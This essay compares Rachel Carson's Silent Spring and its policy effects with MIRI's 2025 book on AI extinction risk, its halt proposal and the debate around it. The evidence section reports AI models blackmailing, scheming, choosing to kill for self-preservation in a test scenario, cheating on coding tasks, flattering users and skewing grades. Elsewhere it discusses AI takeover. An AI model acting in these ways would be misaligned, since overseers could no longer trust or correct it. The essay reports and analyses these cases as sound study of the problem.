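# Silent Spring as a Model for MIRI's Book on AI Extinction Risk

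## How Silent Spring changed pesticide policy

*Silent Spring* (1962), by the American biologist Rachel Carson, is a popular book about the harm that synthetic pesticides do to wildlife and, she argued, to people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also a popular book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, call for an international halt to building AI that surpasses humans. Carson's book is the standard example of a popular book that helped to change policy, so its history gives some indication of what another such book could achieve.

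Carson's main subject was DDT and its chemical relatives, the chlorinated hydrocarbons. American factories began mass-producing DDT during the Second World War, for use against typhus and malaria. Farmers adopted it after 1945 because it was cheap and kept working long after a spraying. *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) gives this background; it was published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal body that eventually cancelled most uses of DDT. The chemicals' persistence was also a problem, because they stay active in soil for years, collect in fat and usually grow more concentrated at each step of a food chain. One of Carson's examples, from 1963, was Big Bear Lake in California. The lake had been treated with a related chemical at 0.2 parts per million, and tests later found 200 parts per million in the fish and 1,700 in a fish-eating pelican.

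Federal law offered little protection against this. The historian Mark Stoll (2012) notes in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World* that before 1962 the law dealt mainly with ineffective or fraudulent products. If the Department of Agriculture refused to register a pesticide, the manufacturer could insist on registration "under protest" and sell it with no warning on the label.

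### From the magazine serial to the Senate

The *New Yorker* ran the first of three excerpts from *Silent Spring* on 16 June 1962, and Houghton Mifflin published the book on 27 September. After the excerpts appeared, President Kennedy asked his science advisers to look into Carson's claims. On 29 August, a month before the book came out, he told a reporter that government agencies were already examining pesticides, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". The book brought her claims to more readers. The Book-of-the-Month Club chose it for October, and it stayed on the best-seller list for thirty-one months. Many of those readers already knew Carson's work, as her earlier book *The Sea Around Us* had spent eighty-six weeks on the same list.

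Chemical companies also acted against the book before publication. Velsicol, which made the insecticide chlordane, threatened to sue Houghton Mifflin for libel. Stoll reports that the industry's trade association spent $25,000 on advertisements, pamphlets and letters to editors. Linda Lear, Carson's biographer, puts the whole industry's spending at $250,000 in her introduction to a 2002 edition of *Silent Spring* (1962). Stoll's figure covers only the association, which may explain part of the difference. Monsanto published a parody about a country starving for lack of pesticides. Some opponents called Carson a hysterical woman or a probable communist, while fairer critics complained that she had left out the benefits of the chemicals. The campaign seems to have spread her argument more than it damaged it. The *New York Times* had run a headline about the "noisy summer" by 22 July, before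 bookshops had any copies to sell.

On 3 April 1963, CBS devoted an hour of *CBS Reports* to the dispute. An estimated ten to fifteen million people watched. Carson, who was hiding her breast cancer from the public, came across as calm. The industry's spokesman, the chemist Robert White-Stevens, wore a white lab coat and warned of a return to the Dark Ages. The next day, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut announced hearings on pollution that would include pesticide regulation. Television brought the dispute to people who would never read the book, but this depended on a network being willing to air it.

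*Use of Pesticides*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee, appeared on 15 May 1963. A professor of medicine chaired the panel that wrote it, and the members included the director of an agricultural experiment station and a man from the Massachusetts Audubon Society. The panel held that pesticide use must continue for food production and disease control, but found that officials had better evidence that products worked than that they were safe. The government had set legal residue limits for dieldrin, aldrin and chlordane, among others, although nobody had established a dose that left test animals unharmed. The panel wanted to end protest registrations, publish the safety data, and steadily reduce persistent pesticides, with the goal of eliminating the toxic ones. It wrote that until *Silent Spring* appeared, "people were generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides".

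When Kennedy released the report, he said he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations. No author could have brought this about alone. According to Stoll, it did much to silence the critics, and reviewers abroad often mentioned that the president's panel had supported Carson.

Ribicoff's hearings opened the following day, and Carson testified on 4 June. "You are the lady who started all this," he told her, in the transcript that the U.S. Senate published as *Interagency Coordination in Environmental Hazards* (1963). Her requests were specific:

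- strict control of aerial spraying, and no more of it than essential purposes required
- advance notice of public spraying programmes, and redress for people harmed by a neighbour's sprays
- medical research and teaching on pesticide poisoning
- sale only to people able to understand the hazards
- a part for the health and interior departments in registering chemicals, which Agriculture then did alone
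- approval of a new pesticide only where no existing chemical or method would do the job
- research into methods of pest control that need few chemicals or none

Carson's strongest request was for the government to reduce and "ultimately to eliminate" pesticides that leave long-lasting residues, which would eventually have included DDT. This was still a request for restraint, limited to one class of chemicals and with no deadline, and the president's advisers had made it three weeks before her. Even The New Atlantis' *Reading Rachel Carson*, an essay that finds serious flaws in her arguments, accepts that she did not want to do away with chemical pesticides altogether.

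### The decade before the DDT order

The first legal results were modest. Congress amended the main pesticide statute so that labelling would cover safety. In 1964 the Secretary of the Interior directed his department to avoid chlorinated hydrocarbons on its lands unless it had no substitute.

The advisers' 1963 report continued to have an effect after the headlines stopped. In November 1966 George Mehren of the Department of Agriculture cited its recommendations when he asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a study of persistent pesticides. The resulting committee reported in 1969. The EPA counts both reports among four government reports of the 1960s that favoured phasing out DDT over a limited period. This slightly overstates the 1963 report, whose recommendations set no date.

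From 1967, the newly formed Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and older groups such as the National Audubon Society and the National Wildlife Federation sued to restrict DDT at the local and federal levels. Between late 1967 and August 1970, the Department of Agriculture cancelled one use of DDT after another. Carson had given the groups much of their case and made the public aware of DDT, but they also needed lawyers and legal standing, which she could not have provided.

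The Nixon administration created the EPA in 1970, and on 2 December it took over pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture, which was also responsible for promoting farming. Carson had asked only that other departments share in decisions about pesticides. She died in April 1964, and the pressure that produced the agency had more recent sources. Stoll points to the oil-well blowout at Santa Barbara, the fire on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland and the huge turnout for the first Earth Day in April 1970.

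Even then, the agency acted only under a court order, which followed an EDF suit. In January 1971 it gave notice that it intended to cancel every remaining DDT registration. Two months later its Administrator declined to halt sales immediately, for lack of evidence of an imminent hazard. DDT companies asked for a hearing, and 125 expert witnesses testified at it between August 1971 and March 1972. On 14 June 1972, two days short of ten years after the first *New Yorker* excerpt, the Administrator announced the cancellation of the remaining crop uses, effective at the end of the year. A few agricultural registrations lasted until April 1973, according to ELR's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973). Public health uses and exports stayed legal throughout.

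### How much the book caused

American use of DDT was falling before Carson's serial appeared. It peaked in 1959 at about 80 million pounds and had dropped to just under 12 million by the early 1970s, so it had already shrunk by about 85 per cent before the 1972 order ended it. The Forest Service barred spraying near water on some of its land in 1957. Its parent department, Agriculture, began to phase DDT out of its own programmes in 1958, and cut the area it sprayed from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967. The EPA gives four reasons for the national decline: insects had grown resistant, better alternatives had come on the market, the public was worried, and governments had tightened the rules. It does not say how much each contributed. Carson can take some credit for the public's worry and, through it, the tighter rules, but resistance and competition would have reduced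 sales without her.

Several events had also frightened the public already. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the health secretary announced that some cranberries carried a weed killer known to cause thyroid cancer in rats, and growers lost most of their season. In 1962, as the book was coming out, newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had blocked American sales of thalidomide, a drug that had caused terrible birth deformities in Europe and Canada. Fear of nuclear fallout was near its height, and Carson deliberately used it. The first pollutant she named was strontium 90, a product of nuclear explosions, and she compared pesticides with radiation as dangers that nobody could see or avoid. Stoll ranks these events third among his reasons for the book's success, after Carson's fame and the quality of her prose.

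Murray Bookchin's *Our Synthetic Environment*, which flopped, offers a rough comparison with *Silent Spring*. Bookchin, an anarchist writer, published it in 1962 under the name Lewis Herber. Oxford University Press' *A prescient voice on climate change* (2015) dates it to June, the month of Carson's serial. In his *Dissent* essay *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring*, Yaakov Garb finds almost all of her case against pesticides in under twenty pages of Bookchin's book.

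Garb grants that Carson was the better writer and had the scientific training, but he gives much of the credit to her political caution. She seldom named companies, and she blamed bad practice on ignorance or arrogance, while Bookchin blamed the profit motive and wanted to break up industrial society. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the books also differed in fame, access to the *New Yorker* and how much room they gave to pesticides. Peter McCord's *Divergences on the Left* (2008) describes Carson and Bookchin as working on different problems altogether. Still, the comparison shows that publishing the facts with a major publisher was not enough by itself in 1962.

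Garb also argues that Carson, by cautiously avoiding the economics of farming, left the causes of heavy pesticide use in place. Lear similarly calls the effort to reduce pesticide use one of the major policy failures of the environmental era.

Silent Spring's effect varied by country. It caused more controversy in Sweden, where newspapers had already been reporting that treated seed was killing birds, than in the United States. In 1967 Sweden became the first nation with a comprehensive environmental agency. The House of Lords debated the book for more than five hours, but it changed less in Britain because the government had been regulating farm chemicals for a decade and had already persuaded industry to restrict treated seed after thousands of game birds died. The British case suggests that American officials would eventually have restricted these chemicals even without Silent Spring,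 though perhaps later and with weaker legislation.

Carson's effect on pesticide policy is clearest in the first year after Silent Spring was published, when Kennedy, his advisers and Ribicoff all named her as a reason they were paying attention to pesticides. By 1972 her influence had passed through so many other people and events that no one can now isolate it.

### The charge about malaria

The most serious accusation against Carson is that she brought about a ban on DDT and so caused millions of deaths from malaria. Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked for American Cyanamid, made an early version of this accusation in 1971, when he predicted that an American ban would turn the world against DDT and wreck the campaign against malaria. A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* claims that the ban killed more people than Hitler, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute,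 a libertarian group, later set up a website to argue that Carson was wrong.

Historians reply that the order left public health uses and exports alone. The 2001 international treaty restricting DDT also made an exception for malaria control. Stoll attributes the decline of spraying in poor countries to resistance, writing that farmers had used so much DDT on crops that mosquitoes everywhere were becoming resistant by the early 1970s. According to Stoll, this led the World Health Organization to give up DDT reluctantly. Carson had warned of such resistance in the book. This evidence refutes the claim that a ban took DDT away from malaria programmes. Jukes's original point, that stigma might discourage donors and governments, is harder to test. American exports of DDT halved between 1970 and 1972, before the order took effect, but the totals do not show how much of the fall was due to stigma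 and how much to resistance.

### Conditions that seem to have mattered

This list is a judgement about what helped, because nobody can test whether pesticide policy would have changed if one of these factors had been missing.

- Carson was already a trusted and best-selling author, and a leading magazine carried her argument to officials before the book came out.
- People could see some of the harm, such as dead birds, and recent scares had taught them to fear the rest.
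- She asked for steps that existing agencies could take one at a time, and growers had substitutes for the worst chemicals.
- An official scientific panel examined her claims and largely upheld them within a year.
- Organised groups, some of them older than the book, kept up the pressure in court for years after her death.
- The main target was already losing its usefulness, which lowered the price of giving it up.

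## MIRI's case for a blunt popular book

Unlike Carson, who was a best-selling author before she wrote *Silent Spring*, Yudkowsky and Soares had never written for a mass market, and people who knew of MIRI knew it mainly for technical research. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In December 2020 Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke.

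In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would come before research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. The staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop development of the most capable AI systems for a very long time. Events in 2023 had raised their hopes. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's leaders still thought political efforts very unlikely to succeed, but they rated every other plan lower. One staff member dissented, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage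 and that better technical evidence, aimed at government scientists and the AI companies, would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

### The 2024 communications strategy

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on 29 May 2024. The plan's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba expected legislators' usual bargaining to weaken most bills against extinction until they were ineffective. She thought legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they came to understand that misaligned superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at essentially every mental task and has the wrong goals, would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI's smaller request in the meantime was for governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", the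 controls and procedures that would let them halt dangerous development later if they chose to.

Policymakers and their staff were therefore the main audience. Some could not check MIRI's claims themselves, so Duleba also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, particularly those with a background in national security. She did not expect to persuade most recognised AI experts and did not think MIRI had to. The public's role was to put pressure on elected officials, who want to please their constituents. Even an unpopular measure would benefit from entering the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming absurd. She wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" that window rather than merely shift it.

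Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to save MIRI's credibility for when it counted. She gave three reasons for declining. Many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something weaker in public, so nobody was taking the candid approach. Audiences could also tell when someone was managing them and had grown numb to it. The third reason, which she thought was probably the most important, was that nobody will accept a demand as large as a worldwide shutdown unless they hear the full case for it. She conceded that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term.

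That last argument is sound, but it applies only to someone who already wants a shutdown. A group that wants safety tests or public reporting can make its case without convincing anyone that extinction is likely. MIRI had little evidence in 2024 for the separate claim about what audiences respond to.

Soares argued for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written in the months before the book came out. His example was SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to mention extinction explicitly and ask for strong rules. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite. He thought politicians had taken such rules for an attempt by established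 companies to keep out competitors, and that this was partly excusable because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He admitted that the episode fitted both views.

The rest of Duleba's plan was fairly conventional. She divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news. Someone might first hear of the danger on a talk show, look MIRI up, read a book, and then keep seeing reminders by following MIRI's staff online. She wanted to begin with the rock content because its benefits would last longest. MIRI was considering a new website, "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and a detailed online reference for everything the book had to leave out.

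She also listed work that MIRI would leave to others. It would not invest in grass-roots organising or protests, which she thought did not suit its strengths, although some staff joined protests as individuals. It also would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones it would be too late. MIRI also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already limited, but a book with his name on the cover and the media tour that followed did not help with that.

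MIRI had few people to carry this out. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe counts two people on the communications team at the start of that year and three hires by the end of April. The staff agreed about the danger and the need for a global halt, but disagreed surprisingly widely about how audiences think. Senior people knew the mistakes that clever technical readers make, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Writers on each side doubted the other's approach, and by spring Duleba thought this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. The team started testing messages and interviewing people, but much of that work remained at the end of the year. Soares dated the start of work on the book to more than a year before May 2025, so he and Yudkowsky wrote much of it while their colleagues were still arguing about how to reach readers.

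### The argument and the halt

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) begins with how companies make AI. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what goals the system has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent system made this way will have goals of its own, which will differ unpredictably from the intended ones. The difference may do little harm in a weak system, but they argue that a superintelligence would pursue its goals with abilities people could not match, and would have no reason to leave them the resources they need to live. They illustrate this with one possible extinction scenario, and conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques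 and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They do not oppose building such machines for ever. Duleba's strategy even describes it as tragic if humanity never builds them, provided that it first learns how to do so safely.

MIRI's main demand is an enforced international halt to the development of more powerful AI, which goes much further than Carson's request that the government phase out one class of pesticides. The book suggests that nobody should own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In reply to the objection *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, MIRI concedes that something would be lost, but notes that the limit would hamper few people, since nine of the Nvidia H100 chips it has in mind would cost at least $270,000. It argues that setting the limit too low would slow some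 interesting projects, but setting it too high could kill everyone. The halt would also cover research, because more efficient algorithms might one day let people build dangerous systems on too few chips for inspectors to notice.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the book's online companion, gives the idea a legal form. It has these main provisions:

- Governments would have 120 days to gather every cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s, twice the book's figure, into declared and monitored sites.
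- They would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of an existing model beyond 10²³.
- Developers could make runs below 10²² freely. Governments would report anything between that and the ban in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could pause it.
- Countries outside the treaty would have no access to the controlled chips.

MIRI describes the thresholds as guesses and says that its staff are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

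MIRI's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that any country that understood the threat would fear for its own survival and want the treaty enforced. This applies Duleba's premise about legislators to whole states, and it depends heavily on what "understood" means. A government that thought extinction possible but unlikely, or that expected a rival to cheat, could still decide to race. Vice President J.D. Vance hinted at this after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. When an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Soares took the answer as a good sign, since Vance was at least discussing the real problem.

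### Getting people to speak

When MIRI announced the book in May 2025, its staff explained how they thought it could change minds. In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Bensinger gave two immediate causes of the race to build superintelligence: too few people knew of the danger, and some who did were afraid of looking silly if they said so. Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, called the second problem a logjam. A book can inform readers who don't know of the danger, but the fear of looking silly is harder to address because it depends on what other people are saying. MIRI hoped that if enough respected public figures spoke openly, others would risk less by joining them.

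Soares had seen something like this at a dinner with an elected official. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggested that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, which could begin in as little as three years. The story fits Soares's argument, but it is a single private conversation and he could not share the details.

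The endorsements were better evidence. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, recommended the book, as did the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. MIRI had some remote connection to these people, and almost everyone it reached that way responded well. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. The drafter of SB 1047 who had disagreed with Soares said the praise was "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but that success in 2025 did not show that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

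Some people who endorsed the book did not endorse its demands. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on arms control in the Obama White House, found the book's argument about extinction compelling and called for collective action by governments. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was sceptical that current development would lead to extinction, but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, told readers they need not agree with the predictions or prescriptions. Such statements could make the subject respectable, as MIRI's mechanism required, but they did less to build support for a halt.

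The people MIRI most wanted to persuade mostly stayed silent in public. In *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, reported that many members of Congress, executive branch officials and their staff declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. This supports MIRI's diagnosis that people were hiding their concern, but it also shows that endorsements from a dozen or so prominent people had not yet been enough to change that.

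### The launch

Yudkowsky called the book "probably the best of the desperate hopes remaining", and MIRI planned its release around the way bestseller lists work.

1. The authors kept the book short, at about 60,000 words. Yudkowsky repeatedly wrote far too much and Soares cut it down, and some of the leftovers went into the online companion.
2. They went to an established publisher, Little, Brown and Company, and accepted a publication date of 16 September 2025. MIRI expected a much smaller audience if it published the book itself.
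3. They asked supporters to find well-known endorsers before 30 May, in time for the publisher to print the praise in or on the book.
4. They asked for preorders before the first printing in mid-June, or failing that the second in mid-July. Early orders affect the size of the print run, and so how many copies shops stock and how prominently they display them.
5. They aimed for 10,000 preorders, which the publisher thought would give a good chance of a place on the bestseller list. Soares described 20,000 as "a big deal", and Bensinger thought 50,000 would astonish the industry. All preorders count towards first-week sales, which decide a book's place on the list, and a high place brings in more readers.
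6. They lined up interviews and podcasts for mid-September, and held online events for people who had preordered.

MIRI asked supporters not to buy copies just to inflate sales figures. Buying five or ten for friends was fine, but *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that orders of more than about 50 could count against a book. The preorder campaign relied on a community of supporters that MIRI had built over twenty years. Such a community can put a book on a bestseller list without proving that strangers want to read it.

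*IABIED and Memetic Engineering*, a review of the book, suggests that the authors wrote the text for people the public listens to and chose the title to stick in everyone else's minds. On this view, even a critic who mocks the book has to repeat its claim. The title also made the endorsements more important, because a stranger who sees it may wonder whether the authors are cranks, and praise from a former Federal Reserve chairman partly allays that doubt.

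In June or July, Soares wrote that, if MIRI did its job well, there was "a real chance" that politicians, journalists and ordinary people would take the danger seriously by the end of 2025.

### MIRI and the incrementalists

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe thought this approach was mistaken. The blogger Scott Alexander described the disagreement in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), released four days before the book. When he was advising on grants the year before, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with better credentials or more famous supporters, and MIRI answered "moral clarity".

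Alexander is an incrementalist, meaning he favours achievable partial measures over an immediate halt. Incrementalists put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 per cent and are unsure what to do about it. For now they want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, and study how AI systems form goals. They hope to decide on stronger action later, when the danger is clearer and the public more willing. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the chance of catastrophe at around 95 to 99 per cent. With odds that high, MIRI considers partial measures nearly useless and waiting for a clear warning too great a gamble. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that some incrementalists think a halt would be impossible to implement, and would ruin the world economy if it were implemented.

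The two sides also disagree about persuasion. Incrementalists think moderation lets them keep talking to governments, universities and companies. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly. Alexander believes that both sides are sincere and would not change their message for publicity, but that each also thinks its own message is better publicity. This belief is convenient for both sides, and neither had much direct evidence for it before September 2025. Both may be partly right, since an official who wants a workable bill may respond to a different message than a voter who has never thought about AI.

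## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Few people have publicly compared *If Anyone Builds It* with *Silent Spring*. The clearest use of the analogy is about another book, *Obsolete* (2026), which covers the AI industry's attempt to replace human labour. Its author's "wildest dream" was that it could do for AI what *Silent Spring* did for environmentalism, or what *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's attack on the car industry, did for consumer safety. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (2024) compares the AI safety and environmental movements. Its author, who had studied how environmentalism became partisan, thought AI safety felt "sort of like environmentalism in the 1960s", still young and with most of the public undecided.

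Two reviewers had hoped that Yudkowsky and Soares's book would play a similar role to Carson's. The reviewer for Transformer, a publication about AI, imagines a "civilization-shifting book that jolts everyone awake" and leads to new policy, then says that this is not that book. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes hoping for a foundation text for public debate about AI safety and being disappointed. Neither MIRI nor the better-known reviewers seem to have compared the two books in detail, so the comparison below is not theirs, and MIRI never promised to live up to it.

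### Evidence

Carson wrote about chemicals that people had been spraying for years. In *Repercussion Section*, Steingraber counts more than fifty pages of citations behind Carson's critique of nineteen pesticides. In *How NIMBYs hijacked the climate movement*, Demsas (2026) reports expecting to hate *Silent Spring* but finding it "thorough, dense, and methodical" and very persuasive. Carson had to infer harm to people from harm to animals, but Kennedy's advisers could compare her claims with laboratory tests and residue measurements.

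No panel can check a superintelligence in this way, because nobody has built one. Even *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay in favour of mass campaigning, concedes that "nothing has really happened… yet". This difference weakens the analogy but not MIRI's warning, because a warning about extinction is useless if it comes only after the proof.

Critics also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had neglected the evidence that did exist. Transformer's reviewer complained that they made too little use of research showing that many of their concerns had begun to appear in real systems. Some of that research is in the book's online supplement, which lists six cases:

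- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
- Models from several companies chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
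- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue these cases fit their theory that training gives AIs alien drives, which mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that all six are recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that a theory of how training works should make predictions researchers can test on today's models. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

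Their first objection is a stronger argument against calling AI "alien" than against calling it dangerous. As one commenter on their essay noted, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be disastrous. The objection about testing is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and his colleagues think the same reasoning could dismiss a coworker's home-made cookies as a possible plot to poison the office. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right to discount friendliness that training produced, but training also produced the blackmail and the cheating, so they need to explain why the bad behaviour is better evidence of a chatbot's goals.

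Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk, calls its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She points out that Yudkowsky already expected AIs to have strange values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write those values by hand. In the book, he and Soares reach the same conclusion from the fact that engineers grow AIs instead. They also say that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, because with gradual progress developers can learn from weaker systems first. The book mentions this leap in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it.

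Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains why in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gives the example of a ruler who tries to prevent a coup by giving his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but the general's behaviour while he is too weak to rebel is still little evidence of what he will do once he is strong enough. This is a serious argument, and the book would have been better if it had made it at length. Bensinger also says that the extinction scenario in the middle of the book assumes gradual progress, whereas Collier read the same chapters as describing a sudden leap. She already worries about superintelligent AI and knows the older arguments well, so if she misread those chapters, many newcomers probably will too.

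Newer evidence may fill some of the gaps. A reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes had objected that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things, then reposted the review with a note about a study by Anthropic. Researchers in the study asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but 3 per cent of the time when told that a good grade would. The result suggests that models will change how they do a task to get an outcome they prefer. But the outcome here was sparing somebody punishment, so the study gives little support to the book's further claim that an AI's wants will be fatal to people.

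The reviewers' complaints about evidence therefore count partly against MIRI's book itself. Carson put her sources in the same volume as her argument. A commenter on Transformer's review rightly notes that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages and that the supplement to MIRI's book goes into far more detail. Each chapter ends with a code that readers can scan to reach the supplement, but some may not bother, and audiobook listeners are even less likely to.

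### The remedy

Officials could carry out Carson's requests one at a time, and a single department could start without waiting for another country. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose works only if rival powers join it. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* says they leave no room for compromise. They would close even Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever started.

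Some of the most useful criticism came from people who share much of MIRI's worry. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris calls the first two parts of the book the best explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, but suggests skipping the third, which contains the remedy. Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with both authors, objects that they conflate two claims. The more careful claim is that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques. The other, made in the title, leaves out the condition about today's techniques. Companies might build superintelligence decades from now, after long experience with powerful but weaker systems, and the title is true only if those changes make no difference. Shlegeris thinks they could make a large difference and that the book barely discusses them. He expects many chances to reduce the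 risk before then, so he prefers incremental measures.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, criticised the proposed halt more directly. He thought it extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful, since stopping the leading companies would let others catch up and leave more competitors if development resumed. He also thought it distracted people from practical work on safety and governance. He suggested that governments wanting a ban could target particular kinds of AI, such as systems trained to carry out long tasks.

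Bensinger answered that calling a proposal unlikely can help to make it so, and that many policies look hopeless and then suddenly look possible. He doubted that campaigning for limits on chips took much away from other safety work. He also asked people who would support a halt under some conditions to say so publicly. He argued that there was still a good chance of disaster on MacAskill's own assumptions, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

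But Bensinger had misread MacAskill, who replied that he supported government monitoring of computing power and valued having the option to slow AI down. MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 per cent and favoured combining many measures that each help a little, which he called "everything and the kitchen sink". He still leaned towards thinking that faster progress at the moment was mildly good, but he and Bensinger agreed on more than either had realised. In a conversation that Bensinger published, Shlegeris told him that the weaker claims they shared mattered most for decisions, and that the book centred on a stronger claim that Shlegeris and MacAskill rejected.

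This seems right as a criticism of the book. A reader could support monitoring chips, or preparing to stop, while thinking that humanity will probably survive, but the title and the argument give such a reader little encouragement. The book also does little to defend its specific measures. Transformer's reviewer accepts that people with the authors' beliefs would want drastic action, but complains that the book hardly explains why other proposals would fail. The reviewer also thinks the book makes its policy sound needlessly shocking by dwelling on the bombing of data centres, since a threat of force backs every international agreement.

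MacAskill also feared practical harm. The year before, he had tried to persuade someone rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. The person took the risk seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea, and the conversation failed. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's *Time* article was largely responsible. This is one anecdote from before the book, but it shows how an ambitious demand can put off someone who might have funded smaller ones.

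Environmental history partly supports each side. AI Impacts sees no problem in telling policymakers about both a modest request and a more ambitious hope, roughly as MIRI does with its off-switch and its halt. But it also warns against losing badly. Environmentalists and their allies backed an energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries in 1993, and the Kyoto Protocol, whose terms the Senate had already unanimously rejected, in 1997. Both efforts failed and gave opponents something to rally against.

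The size of MIRI's demand is a strategic mistake if Shlegeris and MacAskill are right about AI, because MIRI is passing up allies and achievable gains. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a request as modest as Carson's could be granted in full and everyone would still die. Carson's success is poor evidence for either view, because she never asked a government to give up something it thought its rivals would keep.

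### The messenger and the prose

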